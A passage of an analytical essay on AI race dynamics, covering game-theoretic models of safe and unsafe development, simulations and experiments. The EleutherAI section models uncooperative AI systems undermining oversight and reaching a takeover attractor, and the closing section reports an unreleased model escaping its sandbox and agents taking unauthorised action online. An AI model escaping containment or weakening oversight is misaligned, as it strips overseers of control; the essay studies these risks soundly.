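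The first row depends on the model averaging payoffs per round, which gives a team that finishes sooner a higher payoff even if it wins nothing extra. If payoffs were instead totals for the whole race, and the prize still dominated, an unsafe population would never do better than a safe one, and safety would be stable at any risk above one half, regardless of v.

Safety is harder to sustain when more teams compete. With N teams, the paper's payoffs imply that a safe population is stable only if the risk p exceeds 1 − 1/(Nv), because a lone unsafe team takes a prize that N safe teams would have shared. For five teams and v = 1.5, p has to exceed 0.87.

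Long races can behave quite differently. If W is so large that the prize hardly matters, the same values of b, c, q and v with a disaster risk of 0.1 give R = 1, T = 1.08, P = 1.35 and S = 1.8. Each strategy earns more than the other when it is rare, so the population settles at about 85% safe. Unsafe developers can't take over because they lose their share of the market to safe rivals whenever they are exposed.

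Conditional safety also becomes effective in long races, since one slow round makes little difference. However, the payoffs overstate its effectiveness. A conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe one works unsafely from the second round onwards, but the model assigns it no disaster risk. If it faced the same risk as its opponent, it would do only about as well.

### Finite populations and long-run averages

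The replicator equation describes a population so large that chance averages out. In a finite population, a developer picks another at random and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns and β is the strength of selection. With β = 0.01, a developer has a 52% chance of copying one that earns 10 more. An unlikely run of copying can therefore carry the population across the threshold. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, so a population that has become uniform can change again.

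Researchers usually summarise such a model by its long-run average. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an early draft of the same work, reports averages of 81% always unsafe, 10% always safe and 9% conditionally safe for a population of 100, with v = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.75. These percentages are shares of time, not shares of developers, because the calculation assumes that new strategies appear so rarely that one takes over completely before the next arrives. The population is therefore entirely unsafe 81% of the time and entirely safe the other 19%.

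An average closer to 50% can be more misleading. If the only strategies are always-safe and always-unsafe, the published payoffs give an average of 50% safe at a disaster risk of about 0.77. The unstable mixture is then 49% safe, so the average is almost the same as the level where the population spends the least time.

The average also doesn't show how long each regime lasts. In the draft's example, a single unsafe newcomer takes over a safe population about once in 700 attempts, and a safe newcomer's chance against an unsafe population is eight or nine times smaller. The published version sets β at 0.1 instead of 0.01. At that strength, its payoffs imply that an unsafe newcomer succeeds about once in six trillion attempts. The long-run average is then almost 100% unsafe, although a population that started safe would stay safe for longer than any policy horizon.

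The same method has the opposite fault for a long race, where it misses the stable mixture at 85% safe. It assumes that one strategy takes over before another arrives, so it can only give an average over the two extremes. Its results therefore can't show whether a mixture would last, even when that average is intermediate.

Population size affects how easily chance can push adoption past a threshold. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models users who choose between an AI system that seeks their approval and one that audits its actions for harm. Above a critical level of adoption, the audited system almost certainly takes over. If it starts below that level, it can take over before a limited pool of resources runs out only if the community's effective size is small enough. People who share the same information count as fewer people in this measure. The results for how long crossing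 takes rest on assumptions that the paper states but doesn't prove. In the model, the takeover is permanent, even if the audit turns out to measure the wrong harms.

### Sanctions and rewards

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add developers that always work safely but sanction an unsafe opponent. The sanction slows the opponent and also costs the sanctioner some of its own speed. If both lose an amount k that is smaller than v, the payoffs in a short race imply that a population of sanctioners is stable against unsafe developers when

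p > 1 − 1/(2(v − k))

The sanction thus works like reducing the speed gained by cutting corners. With v = 1.5 and k = 0.5, the minimum risk falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

If k is at least v, neither side ever finishes the race. Both safe and unsafe populations are then stable at every level of risk up to nearly 1. At a risk of 0.5, where only the unsafe population was stable before, the threshold is now about 44% sanctioners. Strong sanctions therefore add a safe equilibrium without removing the unsafe one, so a few sanctioners in an unsafe population would still die out.

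The safe regime is also less secure than this comparison suggests. When no unsafe developers remain, sanctioners earn the same as ordinary safe developers, so their share can drift down until unsafe development becomes profitable again. Han and colleagues find this cycle in part of the dilemma zone, where the population moves from unsafe developers to sanctioners to ordinary safe developers and back.

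Rewards have a related weakness. A rewarding developer gives up some speed to help a safe opponent go faster. If the opponent gains more speed than the rewarder loses, rewarders can resist unsafe developers at lower levels of risk than ordinary safe developers can. But ordinary safe developers accept the help without returning it, so they displace the rewarders. Rewards can still lead a population out of the unsafe state, although few rewarders remain afterwards.

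In the dilemma zone, sanctions reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, except when incentives are costly but highly effective for their cost. Where disaster is unlikely and the model assumes that speed benefits everyone, sanctions can suppress unsafe development that would have been worthwhile, but rewards don't. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high.

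### Users, regulators and the press

Later models treat regulators as players with interests of their own. In Alalawi, Bova and colleagues' *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), safe development is more profitable than unsafe development if the cost of safety is less than the fine multiplied by the share of users who trust AI and by the share of regulators who enforce the rules. In the basic version, enforcement costs regulators money and brings them no benefit, so it dies out and the size of the fine makes no difference.

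The paper considers users who trust AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. Regulators receive funding from adoption. Widespread trust, safety and enforcement can sustain one another if the fine exceeds the cost of safety and the funding exceeds the cost of enforcement. The payoffs also imply that enforcement isn't worthwhile for regulators when few users are willing to trust any of them. A population that starts with little trust can therefore remain without regulation, even under rules that would sustain it in a population that starts with more trust.

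In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) let users decide how often to check AI developers and don't include regulators as players. They find three long-run regimes: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI in wide use, and safe AI in wide use. The safe regime arises when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally.

Their payoffs imply that two of these regimes can be stable under the same parameters. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and unsafe AI does users more harm than good, safe AI in wide use is stable. Unsafe AI with no users is also stable under these conditions, because a developer without customers pays no penalty and would gain nothing by spending on safety. Raising the penalty doesn't change that, but users who try a system and check the result can, because they give developers a reason to be safe.

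Reputation can partly substitute for fines. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) finds that press coverage can lead to safe development, but not if the coverage is too unreliable or if access to it, or safety itself, costs too much.

### How common several stable equilibria are

All these results depend on payoffs that the modelers chose. Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, instead draw every payoff independently from the same bell curve and count the outcomes. For one population with two strategies, their formulas imply that a quarter of games are bistable, a quarter have a stable mixture, and in the remaining half one strategy always takes over.

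At least two stable rest points exist in 34.6% of games with two interacting populations and 41.4% of games with three, though a single stable rest point is still the most common result in both. Stable states in which every population keeps both strategies become rarer, occurring in 5.4% of games with two populations and about 1% with three.

Bistability is therefore unremarkable in these games, but the percentages aren't probabilities for AI governance. Real payoffs don't come from a bell curve, and Song and colleagues get different frequencies when they randomize the equations' coefficients instead of the payoffs. Still, for a single population, the benchmark gives no reason to think two extreme regimes are more likely than a stable mixture.

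### Nations as imitators

Copying plausibly describes start-ups that adopt each other's release practices, but it fits great powers poorly. In a small population, copying and planning can lead to opposite results. In the short race with a disaster risk of 0.75, suppose one of only two nations races. The racer earns 37.8 and the safe nation earns 1.8, so a safe nation that copies success starts racing too. A nation that planned would compare 37.8 with the 51 it could get from mutual safety, and would not start racing. With these payoffs, a lone racer earns more than the average safe nation in any population of four or fewer. Universal safety is therefore unstable under copying in populations that small, although it remains a strategic equilibrium for nations that plan.

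Imitators copy whoever is ahead, and when there are few players, one can get ahead by harming the others. Some governments may judge themselves by their position relative to others, and the imitation model would describe them more accurately.

Developers may also copy mainly within their own country. Suppose that American developers copy only Americans, Chinese developers copy only Chinese, and every race is between the two groups. The short race still has two stable outcomes, with both groups safe or both unsafe. The long race's mixture at 85% is no longer stable, since Song and colleagues prove that a mixture in both groups is never an attractor when all competition is between them. In the long race, one country's developers would instead become safe and the other's unsafe, and which became safe would depend on where they started.

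The models also simplify by giving developers fixed strategies of always working safely or always cutting corners. In the laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), players responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position.

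## Simulations with many parameters

A model in which capability, oversight, investment and public opinion all change together has too many equations to solve by hand. Researchers run such models on a computer, often thousands of times with different parameter values. Simulation lets them include details that smaller models omit, but makes it harder to tell whether a model really has two regimes.

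Four recent simulations come close to modeling how rival nations invest in AI safety, but none gives each nation separate equations for capability and investment in safety. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models two rival economies that develop AGI but has no variable for safety. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, models the oversight of AI systems but doesn't include rival nations. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates humans, AI systems and the institutions that govern them. A 2026 system-dynamics model for pausing AI connects capability with safety research and regulation, but nobody has fitted it to data. These simulations therefore can't show how often rival nations would end up racing. They are more useful as examples of how separate regimes arise in large models and what is needed to demonstrate them.

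### Two groups of results from a single attractor

Like differences between countries, random draws of parameters can produce two clusters of outcomes without two attractors. Suppose that a safety share follows

ds/dt = h − (s − 0.5)³

where h is again a standing incentive from outside. For each value of h, the share has exactly one rest point, at 0.5 plus the cube root of h, and it ends there from any start.

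Suppose a researcher runs this model many times, drawing h uniformly between −0.125 and 0.125. About 44% of the runs end with a share below 0.25, another 44% end above 0.75, and only 12.5% end in the middle half of the range. A histogram has two tall peaks, at 0 and 1, and almost nothing at 0.5.

Every share between 0 and 1 is stable at some value of h, so the model doesn't have two regimes. For example, an incentive of 0.001 holds the share at 0.6 for as long as the incentive continues. The middle of the histogram is nearly empty because the final share is very sensitive to h in that range, so few draws land there.

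Adding the term 0.01(s − 0.5) to the right-hand side makes the model bistable, but only when h is within about 0.0004 of zero. When h is zero, the stable shares are 0.4 and 0.6. Only 0.3% of the draws have h this close to zero, and the histogram looks much the same as before, so we can't tell from its two peaks whether the model is bistable.

### Two economies and a lead that grows or fades

Sytsma's results also fall into two groups because the parameters differ between runs. The model follows a leading economy and a following one. It tracks the gaps between them in AI technology (T), in the use of AI across the economy (D), in hardware (H) and in income (Y). The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between 3 and 24 months. Once that advantage has faded, the gaps follow these equations:

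dT/dt = λ₁T + β min(D, H)

dD/dt = ρT + λ₂D − τ max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = μY + λ₃H

The income gap Y depends on the other gaps and on how quickly each economy can add capital. The table gives the range from which the simulation draws each parameter.

| Parameter | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | how a technology gap changes by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | how a deployment gap changes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
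| λ₃ | how a hardware gap changes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | improvement in technology from using it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | wider use that follows from better technology | 0 to 1 |
| τ | limit that scarce hardware puts on use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | hardware investment from extra income | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A negative λ₁ means that the follower catches up, for example by copying. A positive λ₁ means that better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so the gap keeps widening.

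When hardware is plentiful, a lead fades if λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative and their product is greater than βρ. This is Richardson's stability condition again, with technology and deployment in place of the two nations' arms. For example, if λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, their product is 0.04, so the lead fades if β and ρ are both 0.1 and grows if both are 0.3.

Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it doesn't guarantee the follower will catch up. A richer leader can buy more hardware, use more AI and learn more from using it. With λ₁ and λ₃ at −0.2, μ at 0.05 and capital that adjusts quickly, the lead still grows if β is above 0.6.

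Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, divided evenly among four lengths of head start and two speeds of capital adjustment. Overall, 21% converged towards parity, 28% diverged but stayed below a 100-fold income gap after 20 years, and 51% reached a 100-fold gap. The length of the head start hardly changed how many runs converged (between 20% and 24% in every group), but it did affect how far the others diverged. With fast capital adjustment, 46% of runs reached the 100-fold gap after a head start of 3 months and 62% after one of 24 months.

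The regime therefore depends on the parameters, not on the size of the lead. Once the head start has faded, multiplying every gap by ten multiplies the whole later path by ten, so the model has no critical lead above which catching up becomes impossible. If parity is unstable, the economy that is ahead keeps pulling away, even if its lead is tiny.

The 21% also depends heavily on the range chosen for λ₁. A positive λ₁ makes parity unstable whatever the other parameters are, and 62.5% of the range is positive, so all the converging runs come from the remaining 37.5%. If the range had stopped at zero, about 56% of the runs would have converged. The upper limit of 0.50 is based on estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, and on the assumptions that half of this progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader.

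Some intermediate gaps that look stable after 20 years are still growing or shrinking. Among the runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, but its lead was still growing. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, called the stable gap, the equations and parameters imply that the gap eventually shrinks by about 2% a year, halving in roughly 32 years, although it looks permanent over the 20 years simulated.

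Sytsma also tested presses, or lasting changes to the parameters, as policies that the follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. The most effective one restricts the leader's access to hardware and slows its research. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in 67.5% of cases where λ₁ was negative but in only 6.2% of those where it was positive. A one-time reduction in the lead would only delay the leader. If the gaps are growing at 20% a year, halving all of them gives a delay of about three and a half years.

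These equations don't include safety. The model assumes that developers can deploy AGI reliably, without accidents, misuse or loss of control. Convergence therefore means parity between the economies, which isn't evidence of restraint because both could still be racing.

### Feedback loops without measured parameters

The system-dynamics model for pausing AI includes many of the political processes missing from the RAND model. Its quantities run from 0 to 1, and a capability of 1 stands for full AGI. Capability speeds up its own growth and gives safety researchers better tools, but competes with safety research for resources. It also causes harm, which angers the public and leads to regulation that slows capability growth. Activists speed up this response, and industry lobbying obstructs it.

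A simple version of the argument needs only two equations. Let C be capability and L the level at which regulation would stop it from growing:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = r(C − L)

The difference C − L grows at the rate a − r. If regulation responds more slowly than capability accelerates (r < a), capability grows exponentially. If r > a, capability levels off. For example, with a = 0.5, r = 1, and starting values of C = 1 and L = 0, capability levels off at 2. If a one-time measure had raised the starting value of L to 0.5, capability would have leveled off at 1.5.

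This small model can settle at any level of capability, because growth stops wherever L catches up with C. It does not have two preferred levels with an unstable band between them. If regulation is fast enough, a modest intervention has a modest, permanent effect; otherwise it only delays growth.

In the full model, the strength of most of these links is set by judgement, using values that gave plausible results, and users can change them with sliders. The model treats harmful incidents as a smooth average rate, although real scandals come at irregular intervals and can suddenly change what governments are willing to do. A systematic sensitivity analysis is left for future work. The model is useful for working out which causes to consider, but it does not estimate how likely any regime is.

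### A plateau in the oversight of AI

EleutherAI's model includes oversight in much more detail, but the competition in it is between two kinds of AI work instead of between nations. AI systems already do part of the work of building new AI. This work is either cooperative, which helps people oversee and correct later systems, or uncooperative, which makes that harder. Each kind tends to produce more of itself. The model tracks q, the uncooperative share of AI labour, under a fixed policy on oversight.

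Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, at a rate k that EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative work also reproduces itself, and in the central run it does so as effectively as cooperative work. Oversight catches a fraction O of the uncooperative work, discards 70% of what it catches, and turns the rest into cooperative work.

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour. Faster development therefore changes how soon q reaches its final level, but not the level itself. Human developers matter at the start, when they contribute five times as much as AI does, but their share shrinks as AI labour grows. Once it is negligible, q stays constant when

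k(1 − q) = O[k(1 − q) + q](1 − 0.7q)

The left side is the new leakage, and the right side is the net amount by which oversight reduces the uncooperative share.

In the central run, k is 0.062, q starts at 5%, and oversight has fixed 28% of the uncooperative work. As q rises, O falls, because fewer cooperative systems improve oversight and more uncooperative ones undermine it. There is also more uncooperative work to catch. These two effects balance when q is about 25% and O is about 0.19.

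It takes a long time to reach the final level. If AI labour keeps growing at the assumed rate, q passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour, and 20% more than five years after. The table shows how the final level changes when one part of the central run changes. Most of the results are EleutherAI's own, but those for smaller increases in monitoring and for the two limits at which takeover begins come from solving the published equations.

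| Change from the central run | Final uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| none | about 25% |
| 1.5 times as much monitoring | about 16% |
| twice as much monitoring | about 13% |
| three times as much monitoring | just below 10% |
| known problems fixed six times as fast | just below 10% |
| leakage halved | just below 10% |
| uncooperative work reproduces 30% less effectively | about 10% |
| leakage above about 0.080 | 100% (takeover) |
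| known problems fixed about 40% more slowly | 100% (takeover) |

More monitoring thus brings gradual, lasting improvement. But even extremely fast repair leaves about 8% of the work uncooperative, because developers can fix only the problems they have found. Takeover also becomes more likely if uncooperative systems find very effective ways to reproduce, or if they can undermine oversight much more easily than others can improve it.

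The 25% plateau is an intermediate outcome of the equations, but EleutherAI doesn't present it as a forecast. The model applies when uncooperative work is a small minority. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as a policy failure and considers the results there less informative. At higher shares, uncooperative systems might actively work against cooperative ones, or cooperative systems might run out of capacity to contain them. Governments or developers might also respond to the warning signs by moving resources into safety, which the model's fixed policy rules out.

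The central run also treats all present misbehaviour as reproducing itself in later systems. EleutherAI acknowledges that most of it doesn't today. If only a tenth did, the final uncooperative share would be about 1.5%.

EleutherAI drew seven parameters at random to allow for uncertainty, and 35% of the runs stayed below 10%. A chart of these runs shows a safe band and a dangerous band, but some separation was guaranteed because EleutherAI sorted the runs by whether they ended above or below 10% before drawing the bands. Of the runs that ended above 10%, 12% settled between 10% and 20%.

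### A map of starting states

Chakraborty's simulation comes closest to showing several regimes under one set of rules. Its four variables are human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. In the model, humans and AI systems benefit each other, conflict grows when that relationship becomes one-sided, and governance limits conflict.

Chakraborty fixed all parameters and ran the model from 1,225 starting points, combining 35 levels of AI development with 35 levels of governance. Of these runs, 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI, and 7.0% in a state with little benefit to either side. The starting level of AI development mattered most. Low and moderate levels usually led to coexistence even when governance started weak, while high levels led to domination. The low-benefit outcomes fell in a narrow band between the two.

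These percentages are shares of the starting points on the grid, so they depend on the range the grid covers. If the grid had included fewer high levels of AI development, fewer starting points would have led to domination. The percentages would be probabilities only if the world were equally likely to start from every point on the grid.

Chakraborty also compared three strengths of governance. The coexistence index is high when human wellbeing, AI development and governance are all high and conflict is low.

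| Scenario | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Too much governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

This comparison changes the rules, so it doesn't test whether the same rules can produce several regimes. One lasting outcome has governance between none and too much, and it has the highest score. However, the index counts AI development as a benefit, so strict limits on AI lower the score by definition. Someone who cared only about preventing domination would rate baseline and excessive governance equally, since both have a domination index of zero. The results follow from equations Chakraborty chose to represent a theory and use no data on real societies.

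The mathematical part of the paper explains how the number of regimes can change. With a single variable, its general equation would be

dx/dt = b − ax − νx³

where ν is positive and keeps x from growing forever. If a is positive, there is exactly one rest point, and x reaches it from any start. If a is negative and b is close to zero, there are two stable rest points with a threshold between them. Governance adds to a, while the benefits that humans and AI provide each other subtract from it. In the full model, Chakraborty proves that strong enough governance guarantees a single equilibrium. Strong mutual benefit can make several equilibria possible, much as strong matching did for the two nations.

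### How to test a simulation for two regimes

The basic test is to vary only the starting state, which is how Chakraborty's map was made. If two starting states lead to different outcomes, the researcher can try one halfway between them and repeat this until the threshold is located precisely. The runs must also be long enough, because a researcher who stopped EleutherAI's central run when q reached 15% could mistake a slow rise for an equilibrium.

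Simulations from different starting points can still miss a regime, so the researcher should also set the rates of change to zero and solve for every equilibrium, including the unstable ones that ordinary runs move away from. Repeating this for different values of one parameter traces the stable and unstable branches and shows where they meet.

Doing this for EleutherAI's published equations reveals a second attractor. When almost all AI labour is uncooperative, hardly any cooperative labour is left for oversight, and the uncooperative share stays at 100%. Once human labour is negligible, the equations have these attractors:

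| Leakage | Attractors |
|---|---|
| below about 0.056 | plateau only |
| about 0.056 to 0.080 | plateau and takeover |
| above about 0.080 | takeover only |

At the central leakage value of 0.062, the model has two attractors, separated by a threshold at an uncooperative share of about 93%. If leakage rose to 0.09 for long enough to cause a takeover and then returned to 0.062, the takeover would persist. The plateau rises as leakage increases and reaches about 56% just before it disappears.

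Varying today's starting share would not have revealed this. Human developers do most of the work in the model's first period, and what they build is mostly cooperative. Even if all AI labour were uncooperative at the start, the uncooperative share would fall quickly and end at the same 25%. Takeover would require a large disturbance later, when humans contribute little, and it lies far outside the range in which EleutherAI considers the model valid. The second attractor is therefore a property of the equations and weak evidence about the world.

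Parameters also need to vary together, because changing one can shift the range of another that produces two regimes. With 50% more monitoring, the range of leakage with two attractors moves to between about 0.084 and 0.114. The central value of leakage then lies below this range, and only the plateau remains. Varying leakage alone would not reveal that a moderate increase in monitoring makes takeover impossible in the model.

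The useful result for each combination of parameters is the number of attractors and the size of their basins, which most sensitivity analyses don't report. Chakraborty ranks parameters by how much they affect the coexistence and domination indices, and finds that the benefits humans and AI provide each other matter most for both. This ranking doesn't show whether the three basins remain when the parameters change. A steep change in an index doesn't show that there are multiple attractors either, since the share in the cube example changes steeply with h but has only one attractor.

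The last test is to replace the equations with equally plausible ones. Sytsma points out that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, a lead that now grows without limit could instead settle at a very large but finite size. Sytsma also derived a version in which AI replaces human labour only imperfectly, and found that a lasting economic advantage was still possible. EleutherAI let leakage and reproduction fluctuate over time, which reduced the share of runs that stayed below 10% from 35% to between 20% and 29%. It did not use these fluctuations to look for additional attractors.

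| Model | Different starts, same parameters | All branches traced | Parameters varied together | Other equations tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma | no separate test, but the size of a lead doesn't matter | stability of parity only | yes, with one range largely setting the result | partly |
| EleutherAI | yes, one outcome | no, but the equations imply two attractors | yes, without counting attractors | fluctuating rates only |
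| Chakraborty | yes, three outcomes | no | yes, for the indices only | no |
| Pausing AI | no | no | no | no |

Only Chakraborty's simulation passes the test of different starting points, and it hasn't passed the other tests. A simulation of rival nations would have to pass the same tests and would also need a rule for how each nation changes its safety share when the other changes its own. The two regimes in the two-nation illustration depended on the shape of that rule. Establishing the right shape requires evidence of how real rivals respond to each other, which more simulated runs can't provide.

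## Experiments, policy games and the conduct of states and laboratories

Two-regime models require that each nation raise its safety share when its rival does and, over some middle range, raise it by more than the rival did. Paid experiments, policy games and the recent conduct of AI companies and governments all offer evidence on whether rivals behave this way, but only the experiments have measured how people respond to a rival's moves.

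### A laboratory race for small stakes

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to race in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They could see each other's position and previous choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

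Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. Two unsafe players earned 2 units each, and two safe players earned 1 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that varied between groups. A setback affected only that player, so the experiment covers private danger rather than a shared catastrophe.

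| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. The higher figure at 10% is hard to interpret because they added that group later, after seeing how the others behaved, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

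The lack of a difference between 60% and 90% is surprising, because the payoffs are so different. If players could choose only to be safe throughout or to race throughout, universal safety and universal racing would both be equilibria at any maximum risk between about 52% and 92%. By the formula for a trust dilemma, a player facing a 60% risk should choose safety only if it thinks its opponent is at least 68% likely to do the same. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough. If 56% of opponents raced throughout, a player at 90% would expect about 29 units from safety and 9 from racing. Participants may have found this hard to work out in a 20-minute session, but governments would face a far harder calculation.

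### How strongly players responded to each other

Participants did respond to their opponents. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one. Since they chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, this corresponds to choosing it roughly 46% of the time after a safe move and 67% after an unsafe one, a response slope of about 0.21.

That is far below 1. If two players who respond this way both start with a safe move, each has a 46% chance of choosing Unsafe in the next round, 56% in the round after and about 58% from then on. If both start with an unsafe move, the chance falls from 67% to 60% to 59%. It settles at the same level either way, so an average pair has only one regime.

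But this kind of measurement could not have detected two regimes. An opponent's last move is either safe or unsafe, so if a player responds to that move alone, the player's average choice is a linear function of the opponent's average choice, as in Richardson's equations. Players would have to look further back to produce an S-shaped response, for example by overlooking one unsafe move in ten rounds but giving up on an opponent after three unsafe moves.

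An average can also hide differences between players. If a fifth of participants copied their opponent exactly and the rest ignored their opponent, the slope would still be about 0.2. Two exact copiers who started with the same move, safe or unsafe, would repeat it for the whole race. But random matching would put two copiers together in only about 4% of pairs, and neither pattern would be an attractor, because a single slip would leave the pair alternating between safe and unsafe moves.

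The estimate is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis, and they caution that it doesn't isolate the causal effect of one move on the next. The analysis they had planned allows each pair its own baseline. It finds that after a player has moved safely, an unsafe move by the opponent raises the odds of an unsafe reply by about a third, compared with 90% when pairs don't have separate baselines. The smaller estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some pairs were evidently less safe than others throughout, perhaps because of who was in them or how their race began.

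The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate has the opposite sign, and players who were ahead tended to continue making unsafe choices.

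In the model with capability, these signs determine whether the gap between rivals closes or widens. The experiment contains some evidence of both.

### A change of equilibrium as risk rises

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. Players can always play safe, always play unsafe, or copy the opponent's previous move after starting either safe or unsafe.

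Adding the copiers removes the two earlier equilibria. An always-safe population is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a copier that starts unsafe makes a single unsafe move, stays half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race at a maximum risk of 90%, its chance of a setback is 10%. Its expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for a safe player against another safe player.

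At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, everyone plays unsafe in equilibrium. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for everyone to start safe and then copy their opponent. Losing the race is better than winning it at that level of risk, and a player who starts safe and then copies an unsafe opponent ends up half a step behind, so never faces the setback.

The equilibrium changes here as the danger rises, which is different from having two equilibria at the same level of danger. In this model, lowering the risk from 90% back to 60% would make unsafe play return. The paper's supplement describes the switch from one dominant strategy to another as a phase transition, but it relies on long-run averages, which can't show whether a population's starting point affected the outcome.

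A better test would make some pairs play safe for the first several rounds and others play unsafe, then let all of them choose freely under the same payoffs. If there are two stable regimes, the two groups would keep behaving differently, and pairs would return to their earlier pattern after an occasional slip. The races would have to be longer than those in this experiment, which averaged fewer than ten rounds.

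### Intelligence Rising

Policy games replace anonymous participants with people who know the subject, and let them do almost anything. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports three facilitators' observations from 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn, they divide their research effort between projects and choose up to two policy actions, either of which they can keep secret. The facilitator then decides the outcome, sometimes by rolling dice. Games usually end when someone is about to build radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

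A typical game had 8 to 12 players. The groups included university courses, think tanks, student societies, insurers and, in four cases, AI companies. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

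The results are reported qualitatively, without counts. When all research was public, technology companies almost always raced each other. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and somebody usually broke the agreement. The facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. In quite a few games, the side about to lose attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team that was ready to deploy the final system held it back because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered almost every such team that choice.

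Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that games often went better when players paused development before the last stage, and that a handful ended with successful coordination. Several observations fit the idea that partial progress tends to slip back. When governments took strong action on safety early, they sometimes shifted their attention to other goals in later turns. Agreements often failed after the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in a US election, though players portrayed new Republican presidents in very different ways.

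These games can't show how large any basin of attraction is. All of them began from roughly the present day, so even exact counts of their outcomes would only estimate where that one starting point leads. Finding the edge of a basin would require many games with different initial levels of safety effort or trust. The games also end when transformative AI arrives, whether or not the players' behaviour has settled.

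The rules and the facilitators also affect the outcome. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They recorded only 17 of the 43 games on the standard form. They describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. A game in which races are easy to start and hard to stop serves that purpose well, whether or not real races are like this.

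The games are more useful for showing which responses the models leave out. In the two-nation equations, a nation that is behind can only change its safety share. In Intelligence Rising, one of the most common events was a trailing team stealing the leader's research. A team could therefore catch up without cutting safety, but a careful team could also lose its lead through theft. A single response curve cannot represent either possibility.

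### AI companies in 2026

The companies' conduct in 2026 is the most direct evidence available, and it includes restraint. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training, after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet.

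One company paused and its rival followed, but this does not establish reciprocity, because two companies that ignored each other could have produced the same sequence. If each company pauses when agents get out of control, and these incidents happen at about the same time across the industry, the pauses will coincide even if the response slope is zero. Richardson's defence budgets have the same weakness as evidence, since both sides' spending could have grown for internal reasons.

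Later in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. This is close to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the essay's three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

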